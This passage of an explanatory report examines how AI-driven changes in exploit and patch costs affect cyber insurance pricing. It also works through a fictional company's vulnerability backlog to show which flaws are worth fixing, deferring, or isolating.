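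A 45-day grace period is also close to the 43-day median that Verizon reports for organizations' fixes. If an insurer shortened the period to 14 days for every flaw, well over half of clients' fixes would come too late, and the clause would become a general cut in cover.

### The market in 2026

Cyber insurance prices fell for most of the period in which AI models learned to write exploits. Recamara, citing the insurance broker Lockton, reports that average premiums fell about 11% in 2025, even as incidents became more frequent and costly. HeroDevs cites a broker association's index that fell 3.3% in the last quarter of that year. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reported on October 6, 2026 that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had warned again about Anthropic's Mythos while cyber insurance prices continued to fall.

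Cyber insurance prices have stopped falling in the US. *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the rating agency S&P thinks they could start rising in the second half of 2027. European insurers remain under pressure. Worldwide, claims and expenses are taking a growing share of premiums, a possible sign that prices have fallen too far.

HeroDevs argues that insurers tightened their wording while prices were soft, so a client with old software may have a cheaper policy that covers less. The clauses Coalition saw in mid-2025 support this, since they appeared while prices were falling. Companies comparing premiums from year to year should therefore compare the terms too.

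The rating agency Moody's considers cyber risk one of the most significant exposures for companies. According to Recamara, Moody's believes that AI has so far strengthened existing methods such as phishing and deepfakes rather than created new kinds of attack, and that attackers can now scan networks for flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Moody's expects malware that adapts entirely on its own to be three to five years away.

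Coalition has the most relevant data, because it both insures and scans many small and mid-sized companies. Its *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) draws on claims from more than 110,000 clients and separates the areas where AI has driven up claims from those where it hasn't yet. Underhill's *Coalition* (2026) reports the company's November warning that AI could raise claims and premiums as email compromise and financial fraud become more frequent. The day after Underhill's report, Wood's *Cyber insurance claims have not followed AI vulnerability spike* (2026) quoted Coalition's head in Australia as saying that the surge in flaws found with AI had not produced the claims the market expected.

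Fraud was already the largest category, with email compromise and fraudulent transfers accounting for 58% of Coalition's 2025 claims (*2026 Cyber Claims Report*, 2026). AI makes this crime cheaper by reducing the work needed for each victim. *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) describes an employee who joins a Microsoft Teams call with what appears to be the head of the parent company. Thieves are also relying less on persuading staff. In 20% of transfer frauds, they sent false instructions straight to the bank, according to Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026).

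In the attacker's rule, these claims reflect a fall in m, the per-target cost, and have little to do with F, the cost of building an exploit. If premiums rise in 2027 because of fraud, the increase will not show whether a company's backlog has become more dangerous.

### Why prices may be right

The strongest evidence for low prices is that claims have not become more expensive. Coalition's average claim cost 19% less in 2025 than in 2024. Recamara also reports that Allianz's commercial insurance arm found claims had become somewhat less severe, although Lockton found the opposite.

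Insurers also had room to cut prices. An insurer that pays out 42% of its premiums in claims, the industry's average before the ransomware years, could cut its prices by 11% and still pay out only 47%. Competition should remove margins like that. The tighter requirements introduced from 2021 may also have made clients safer, and Coalition would say its alerts helped. If so, premiums can fall while the threat grows.

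Vulnerabilities also account for a limited part of insurers' costs. According to Allianz, ransomware causes about 60% of large cyber claims by value. Coalition says a third of ransomware incidents in 2024 began with a software exploit, and Beazley Security's figure for the second quarter of 2026 was at most 19%. These figures imply that exploited vulnerabilities cause roughly 11% to 20% of the cost of large claims. If AI doubled such attacks and everything else stayed the same, the cost of large claims would rise by 11% to 20%, about as much as insurance prices move in an ordinary year. If such attacks grew tenfold, the cost would roughly double or nearly triple. The estimate combines data from different insurers and years, and it ignores cases where an intruder uses a flaw after getting in by other means.

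### Why prices may be wrong

Claims could stay flat for a while even if the risk had already risen, for the reasons in the lag example. Other evidence from November 2026 is less reassuring. Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) reports that businesses told the broker Marsh of many more incidents. This is consistent with Coalition's finding, because not every incident becomes a paid claim. Satter's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) describes investigators so busy that they refuse work. One of them, the Israeli company Sygnia, reached its limit when a client in Asia reported a breach on October 29. If victims wait longer for help, their systems stay down longer and each claim costs more.

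Insurers may also miss the effect of AI in their own records. Allianz reports that most insurers aren't set up to track claims in which AI played a part, and that many such losses end up under other headings (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Renewal forms are also failing to keep up with changes in attacks. Sanjose (2026), in *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask*, warns that ransomware gangs have changed how they get in, and that clients may have less cover than they think.

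The larger danger is accumulation, in which one cause hits many clients at once. An ordinary claims history contains almost no information about it. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 2% chance of a $200,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects 200 of them, costing $40 million, and will rarely see many more or fewer. Now suppose a flaw in a shared component lets attackers into a tenth of the clients in one week. The 1,000 extra claims would cost $200 million, about three times the $67 million the insurer collects in premiums.

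If such an event has a 1% chance each year, it adds $2 million to the expected annual cost, or $200 per client. If AI raises the chance to 5%, the added cost rises to $10 million, or $1,000 per client, a quarter of the ordinary cost of claims. Ten years without an event would hardly help the insurer tell these cases apart, because the chance of ten quiet years is 90% at the lower risk and still 60% at the higher one.

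PHP2Shell could have caused many insurance claims at once if attackers had not needed to adapt the exploit to each configuration. If AI agents can tailor an exploit to thousands of different servers, a shared flaw that would have led to a few dozen claims could lead to a thousand.

Chubb treats such losses separately, as Westchester says property insurers do with floods and earthquakes. Its "widespread event" terms have their own limits, excess and coinsurance for attacks through trusted software, severe zero-days, severe known vulnerabilities, and other events such as a large cloud outage. Chubb (2021) describes a severe known vulnerability as one that attackers can easily exploit remotely, with few privileges, to do significant damage. These terms limit what Chubb can lose by leaving clients to bear more of the loss.

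Moody's also says that ordinary property and business policies may have to cover damage that began with a cyberattack, a risk their premiums don't account for.

### How an insurer could reprice

A single 45-day grace period is too long for an exposed flaw that attackers can exploit automatically and unnecessarily short for an internal flaw that they can't. An insurer could use the four questions from CISA's directive to set a different period for each flaw.

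| Flaw | Chubb's grace period | Possible grace period |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-facing, automatable, allows total control | 45 days | 14 days |
| On CISA's or VulnCheck's list of known exploited flaws | 45 days | 14 days from listing |
| Internal, automatable, on neither list | 45 days | 60 days |
| Internal, not automatable, on neither list | 45 days | Until the next major upgrade |

The right-hand column is only a suggestion. It replaces CISA's three-day tier with 14 days because few private companies could meet a three-day deadline. The deadline could also run from when the insurer notifies the client, which would answer the complaint about flaws the client had never heard of. Coalition's clients can already earn a lower excess by fixing critical vulnerabilities within 30 days of notification.

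Umatilla County's quote for a one-year policy required an application signed within 60 days of the start date. By the policy's last day, the insurer's information could have been 14 months old, which is longer than the time between Mythos Preview's release and the end of 2026. Coalition's chief executive, Joshua Motta, has argued since April that one-time checks are "running out of road". Monthly scans during the policy would find new exposed flaws, but HeroDevs says that clients can hardly ever change their terms mid-policy, so the contract has to state in advance what happens when a scan finds one. Internal systems would still need a questionnaire or a scanner inside the network.

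**Surcharges for exposed and automatable flaws.** The surcharge for a flaw is the extra probability of a claim, times the insured loss, divided by 1 − k. If a flaw adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $500,000 claim, the expected cost is $2,500 and the surcharge is about $4,200. A client facing an $8,000 patch will pay the surcharge and leave the flaw open. If AI raises the added probability to 1 point, the surcharge rises to about $8,300, and the client will patch. The client sees the surcharge when deciding whether to patch, but discovers the cost of a sublimit only after an attack. Coalition's finding that one open critical flaw goes with 33% more claims gives a cruder estimate, which would justify a surcharge of up to about $3,200 on the $9,600 premium in the first example.

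The added probability is hard to estimate. EPSS gives the chance that a flaw will be attacked somewhere, rather than at a particular client, and its historical data predates cheap exploits. An insurer that scans 100,000 clients could do better by comparing the claims of clients with and without the flaw every quarter.

**Charges for shared components.** The $1,000 per client in the accumulation example is an average. If all 1,000 extra claims would come from 3,000 clients that run the same component, those clients should pay about $3,300 each and the others nothing. A company can avoid this charge by replacing the component or separating it from important systems, but not by patching faster, because the event may begin with a zero-day. The insurer needs to know what each client runs, and a scan can identify a web server more easily than a library buried inside another program, such as Log4j,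 in which a flaw was found in 2021.

An insurer that made all these changes alone might lose business to rivals that ask fewer questions. Its safest clients would stay for the lower price, and those with the worst backlogs would move to the rivals, whose claims would then rise. For some years the rivals might look more successful, because they would collect premiums before the claims arrived.

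## A sample backlog recalculated

A company with thousands of known vulnerabilities has no time to study each one, but it can sort them into groups and apply the defender's rule to each group. The company and figures in this example are fictional. The company's scanners report 10,000 findings, each a known flaw on a particular system. A breach would cost $1.5 million, and the company is deciding whether to fix each flaw now or leave it open for a year.

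| Group | Findings | What keeps attackers away | Cost of one fix | Yearly chance of a loss | Expected loss | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 exposed to the internet | Building an exploit takes skilled labor | $1,000 | 0.05% | $750 | 1.33 |
| B | 700 exposed to the internet | The attack needs conditions the attacker can't control | $1,000 | 0.05% | $750 | 1.33 |
| C | 4,000 internal | The attacker has to break in first | $300 | 0.01% | $150 | 2 |
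| D | 5,000 in unused code | The flawed code never runs | $300 | 0.0005% | $7.50 | 40 |

Group A might include a flaw in a mail server whose exploit has to get around memory protections. Group B might include one that requires the attacker to be positioned between the mail server and another machine. Group C might include a Windows flaw that gives an ordinary user full control of a computer, and group D a flaw in a library that another program includes but never calls. The yearly chance covers losses only at this company, so it is usually far lower than an EPSS score, which covers attacks anywhere.

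The expected loss in every group is smaller than the cost of the fix, so the company leaves all 10,000 flaws open. Fixing them all would cost $3.7 million, while leaving them open costs an expected $1.39 million a year, slightly less than the cost of one breach.

### Cheaper attacks and cheaper fixes

Suppose AI triples the chance of a loss wherever the need for skilled labor had limited attackers. The increase applies to group A, and also to group C if agents can try known flaws with little effort inside each network they enter. It doesn't apply to group B, where the attacker still needs the right position, or to group D, where the code doesn't run.

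Alternatively, suppose attackers change nothing but AI cuts the cost of every fix by two-thirds.

| Group | Starting point | Attacks on A and C triple | Fixes cost two-thirds less |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $750 against $1,000: leave | $2,250 against $1,000: fix | $750 against $333: fix |
| B | $750 against $1,000: leave | $750 against $1,000: leave | $750 against $333: fix |
| C | $150 against $300: leave | $450 against $300: fix | $150 against $100: fix |
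| D | $7.50 against $300: leave | $7.50 against $300: leave | $7.50 against $100: leave |
| Cost of fixes plus remaining expected loss | $1.39 million | $2.06 million | $0.77 million |

When attacks triple, the company should spend $1.5 million to fix groups A and C, which removes $2.48 million of expected losses and brings its total cost for the year to $2.06 million. Doing nothing would cost $3.04 million and fixing everything would cost $3.7 million, so a company that reacted to the news about AI by patching its whole backlog would do worse than one that ignored the news.

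Groups A and B start with the same figures, so the company can tell them apart only if it knows why it judged each flaw unlikely to cause a loss.

When fixes become cheaper, groups A, B and C all become worth fixing, even with no change in the attackers. A smaller cut of 25% in the cost of fixes would bring groups A and B to break-even, and a 50% cut would do the same for group C, but group D needs a cut of 97.5%. If fixes become cheaper and attacks also triple, the total stays at $0.77 million because the company has already fixed the flaws that became more dangerous.

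### How much the company has to know about AI

Nobody knows how much AI has raised the chance of a loss from a given flaw, but to decide what to fix, the company only needs to judge whether the increase could plausibly exceed the break-even multiplier. The chance of a loss would have to rise 40-fold for group D and by a third for group A.

"Plausibly" can be made more exact. Suppose there is a chance q that AI multiplies the probability of a loss by k, and otherwise AI has no effect. The average multiplier is then 1 + q(k − 1), and fixing pays when this exceeds the break-even multiplier M, so

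q > (M − 1) ÷ (k − 1)

| Group | Needed chance that attacks have tripled | Needed chance that attacks have risen tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| A (M = 1.33) | 17% | 4% |
| C (M = 2) | 50% | 11% |
| D (M = 40) | Never enough | Never enough |

Two managers can therefore agree about most of these flaws even if one thinks the backlog has become unsafe and the other thinks exploitation is still rare. Even the second manager would probably accept a one-in-five chance that attacks on group A have tripled, which is enough to justify fixing that group. Neither would fix group D. They would disagree about group C, so the company should focus on gathering evidence about those flaws.

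VulnCheck counted a 37% rise in first attacks on flaws between one month and one year old. If that rise isn't just the result of better reporting, it would be enough to make group A worth fixing. First attacks on older flaws did not rise, so the company should begin with the newer flaws in group A.

The company should double-check group B, because leaving those flaws open makes sense only if it has correctly identified the obstacle to attacking them. If attacks on group A have tripled, the company should also fix any group B flaw that has more than a one-in-six chance of belonging in group A. Before the company leaves a flaw open because an attacker would need unusual conditions, someone should check what those conditions are.

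### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation covers one year, treats each flaw's losses as independent, and assumes that a fix removes the whole risk.

The one-year limit matters most. The company pays for a fix once, but the risk returns every year. If a group A flaw would otherwise stay open for three years, its expected loss is $2,250, and the company should have fixed it even before AI made attacks cheaper. Counting three years of losses instead of one has the same effect on the decision as cutting the cost of the fix by two-thirds. The one-year comparison is right only if a planned upgrade or replacement will remove the flaw within the year. A company that renews an acceptance every year repeats this mistake each time because it never adds up the losses across years.

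The flaws also aren't independent. If an intruder who reaches a server could take it over through any one of three internal flaws, the company saves almost nothing unless it fixes all three. It should therefore compare the cost of fixing all three with the loss they make possible together. A single breach may also use flaws from different groups, such as one from group A and one from group C. Adding up the groups counts such a breach twice, so the backlog probably causes fewer breaches than the totals imply.

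Some fixes also fail to remove the vulnerability fully. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI's effect on vulnerability research, cites a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% were incomplete. If a fix removes 93% of the risk on average, group A's multiplier rises from 1.33 to 1.43.

### Updates that break systems

An update can also damage the system it protects. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, added this cost to the defender's decision. Let f be the chance that the patch is faulty and R the cost of recovering from a faulty patch. The organization should patch when

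pL ≥ c + fR

The probability f falls as other users install the patch without reporting problems, while p rises as attackers learn to use the flaw. The best time to patch is when the left side first equals or exceeds the right.

To estimate f, the researchers examined 136 CVEs from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had released patches for 112 of them, and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Half of the 20 faults became known within about 17 days. The researchers suggested patching either 10 or 30 days after release, because the discovery of faults slowed at those points.

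Suppose a faulty patch costs the fictional company $2,000 to repair. An 18% chance of a fault adds about $360 to the cost of each fix and raises group A's multiplier from 1.33 to 1.81. Waiting 17 days would halve the chance of a fault and save about $180. If attacks have tripled, each day of delay costs about $6 in expected losses per flaw, so waiting is worthwhile because it costs only about $105. But if criminals are already using the flaw and the company has a 5% chance of a breach this month, each day of delay costs $2,500, and the company should patch immediately.

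The 18% figure is old and probably too high for this purpose, since it includes revisions that would not have harmed most users. Lbath and colleagues cite a later study in which 3% of automated security updates to software components stopped the program from compiling. With a 3% chance of a fault, waiting 17 days would save only about $30, which isn't worth $105. Waiting also works only if others install the update sooner, and Beattie and colleagues joke in a footnote that their advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it.

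### The limit on monthly repairs

The company can't fix 4,300 flaws at once. At $100 an hour, the $1.5 million of work on groups A and C comes to 15,000 hours. A team with 600 hours a month would need 25 months.

The team should start with group A, where each dollar removes $2.25 of expected loss, against $1.50 for group C. Group A then takes five months and group C another 20. The open flaws cause an expected $2.4 million of losses during the wait, about $375,000 less than if the team starts with group C. Doubling the team's monthly hours would halve the wait and save about $1.2 million, roughly three times as much as choosing the right order, even though the total amount of work is the same.

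New flaws also arrive while the team works. If scanners find 250 new internal flaws a month and the team can fix 200, the backlog grows by 50 a month however well the team ranks it. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) warns that this imbalance makes ranking worse, because overloaded staff have less time to judge each finding.

Real organizations seem to be in this position. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) draws on data from the security company Qualys, which counted 78% more instances of flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The median time to close a flaw stayed at nine days, but the share that organizations hadn't touched rose from 12% to 16%.

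Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that AI has caused a general shift of this kind. "Bugonomics" is their word for the economics of finding, proving and fixing software flaws. Flaws used to be expensive to find, so finding them limited how much defenders could do. Now the limit is the work of checking reports, reviewing patches and releasing them. Their model gives the cost of each accepted fix as

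(G + V + R + T) ÷ number of genuine flaws

Here G is the cost of generating reports, V of checking them, R of preparing a fix with tests, and T of reviewing and shipping it. AI sharply lowers G, but if its reports are often wrong, V rises because somebody has to check every report, including the false ones.

Pesoli and colleagues' main example is the web browser Firefox. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities, about one in five. Pesoli and colleagues assume that checking a report takes an expert half an hour to two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour. Under those assumptions, checking costs $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability, which could easily exceed the bill for the model. Other projects show a similar burden. After five months of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, VulnCheck counted more withdrawn or duplicate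 findings than fixed ones in the project's public ledger.

An organization can raise the limit by spending money. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, including 271 that Claude Mythos Preview had helped it find for a single release. Mozilla had connected the AI agents to its existing systems for testing, removing duplicates and releasing updates. Most volunteer projects and many companies have no such systems.

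### Whether AI has made fixing cheaper

The assumed two-thirds cut in fixing costs is most realistic for companies that write their own software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Over a slightly longer period, volunteer maintainers and other outsiders patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of those reports were recent, but some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

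Lbath and colleagues found the same contrast in other programs. Outside maintainers fixed 5% to 26% of the reports that finders sent in bulk, and 58% to 94% of those in carefully selected batches. Fixing hasn't become faster overall either. They sampled 1,417 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, had passed to software makers. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026.

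The password-manager company 1Password tested more than 6,000 AI-written patches for six recent flaws, according to Underhill's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (2026). 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) found that only 26% of the patches removed the flaw without creating a new security problem or wrongly changing the program. Another 54% failed to fix the flaw, added a new one, or did both.

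OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports much better results from a company-wide effort in which agents wrote all the fixes. OpenAI reversed only 0.53% of them, and its staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The two companies' results are not directly comparable, because 1Password chose unusually complex flaws and checked every patch, whereas OpenAI's agents tested their patches against running services and people reviewed the important changes. OpenAI also reverses a fix only when somebody notices a problem, so its figure could miss patches that leave part of a hole open. In addition, OpenAI sells these tools, and its effort involved more than 250 people.

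Poor patches cost money even when reviewers catch them. If an engineer takes an hour to judge each patch, at $100 an hour, and 26% of patches are good, review alone costs $385 per good patch, more than the $333 that a group A fix costs in the cheap-fixing scenario. Computing can add to the bill. *OSS-CRS* (2026) reports that a system that finds and repairs flaws on its own can spend more than $1,000 an hour if nobody sets a budget.

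Sistany doubts that cheaper patch-writing can solve the problem, because most of the cost comes from working out what a change might break, adapting it to older versions, scheduling the release and getting customers to install it. This remains a hypothesis, since Sistany knows of no published breakdown of these costs. If writing the patch accounts for $200 of the fictional company's $1,000 cost, free patch-writing would lower that cost only to $800. The expected loss in group A is $750, so the company would still leave those flaws open.

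Companies that buy their software gain even less from AI patch-writing, since the vendor already supplies the patch. OpenAI found that some fixes its engineers had approved were not running on its machines. By June 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery*, OpenAI considered installing patches a more pressing problem than finding flaws.

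Grouping the work may save more because one update often closes many findings, so the company should count jobs rather than flaws. If a $1,500 update closes 20 internal flaws, each costs $75 to fix, less than group C's original expected loss of $150. Removing duplicates helps for the same reason, and OpenAI identified 37% of its findings as duplicates.

### Reducing the risk without a patch

A company can also make an attack harder or less damaging without changing the flawed code. This often protects against hundreds of flaws at once and doesn't take up patch testers' time.

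Removing exposure turns an internet-facing flaw into an internal one. After attacks triple, this lowers the yearly chance of a loss from a group A flaw from 0.15% to 0.03% and saves $1,800 a year. If ten such flaws are on one server, a single firewall change could save up to $18,000 a year, whereas patching them separately would cost $10,000. The company may not need the service. Beattie and colleagues remark that if an organization can do without a service whenever a patch comes out, it probably shouldn't be running it.

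Suppose the company isolates its customer database from the rest of its network, which limits what an intruder can reach and cuts the cost of a breach from $1.5 million to $500,000. Even after attacks triple, the expected loss would fall to $750 for a group A flaw and $150 for a group C flaw, so both would again be cheaper to leave than to fix. In the first year, isolation would be better than fixing both groups if it cost less than about $1.05 million. It would also limit the damage from stolen passwords and from flaws that nobody has found yet.

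Deleting unused software is the only sensible way to deal with group D. Each of these flaws has an expected loss of $7.50, so a $300 removal pays for itself if it eliminates more than 40 of them. An old program with hundreds of outdated libraries could easily have that many. Lbath and colleagues report that researchers removed 50% to 85% of the code an attacker could reach in an operating system's kernel by leaving out features the machine didn't need. More recently, Anthropic used its model Claude to remove a fifth of the code that strangers can reach in the remote-login program OpenSSH.

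Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence as moderate for removing reachable code and for dividing software into compartments. For isolating systems that can't receive patches, they found official advice but no measured results. They found no test of any of these defenses against an attacker using AI.

### Rules for accepting a risk

The example suggests that each risk acceptance should name in writing the obstacle to an attack: labor, an outside condition, the need for a foothold, or code that doesn't run. Where the obstacle is labor, Sistany recommends recording the assumed price of the attacker's hours. An entry might read, "An exploit would take a specialist two weeks, or about $4,000." When a test shows that a model can write similar exploits for $1,400, the company can search for every acceptance that relied on the higher figure and review them together.

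Security certification shows what happens without such a record. Under the Common Criteria, an international product-security scheme, evaluators can certify a product with known flaws if exploiting them would take too much time and expertise. According to Sistany, evaluators revisit a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when attacks come to require less time and expertise.

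Each acceptance also needs an expiry date, and the break-even multiplier can help to set it. If the chance of a loss grows by a factor g each year, it reaches break-even after

log M ÷ log g years

| Group | Time to break-even if the chance doubles yearly | Time to break-even if it triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 months | 3 months |
| C | 12 months | 8 months |
| D | More than 5 years | More than 3 years |

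The growth rates are guesses, but the table shows why one review period for the whole backlog makes little sense. Group A would need a review every few months. Group D could in theory wait years, but a one-year limit is safer because a software update might start using the dormant code. Group B has the same multiplier as group A, but its expiry date should depend on how long the outside condition is likely to last.

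When an acceptance expires, the flaw should return to the repair queue unless a named person renews the acceptance. Sistany argues that a deferred finding goes to the back of the queue and rarely gets a second look, so the delay becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The renewal form should show the total expected loss for all the years the flaw has been open. For a group A flaw in its third year, the approver would see $2,250 rather than $750.

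The company should review a flaw before the expiry date if a trigger in CISA's directive occurs, such as evidence of attacks. It should also do so if the affected system becomes more valuable, someone exploits a similar flaw in a laboratory, or the cost of fixing falls. Few organizations would think of the last trigger, but in the example it made more flaws worth fixing than the tripling of attacks did.

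Writing 10,000 records at 15 minutes each would take more than four months of the repair team's time. The company can instead write one acceptance for each group of flaws that are on similar systems and accepted for the same reason, and attach the list of findings. An intruder who read such a document would learn which flaws are open and what it would take to exploit them, so the company should restrict access to it and monitor who opens it, as Sistany recommends for any backlog.
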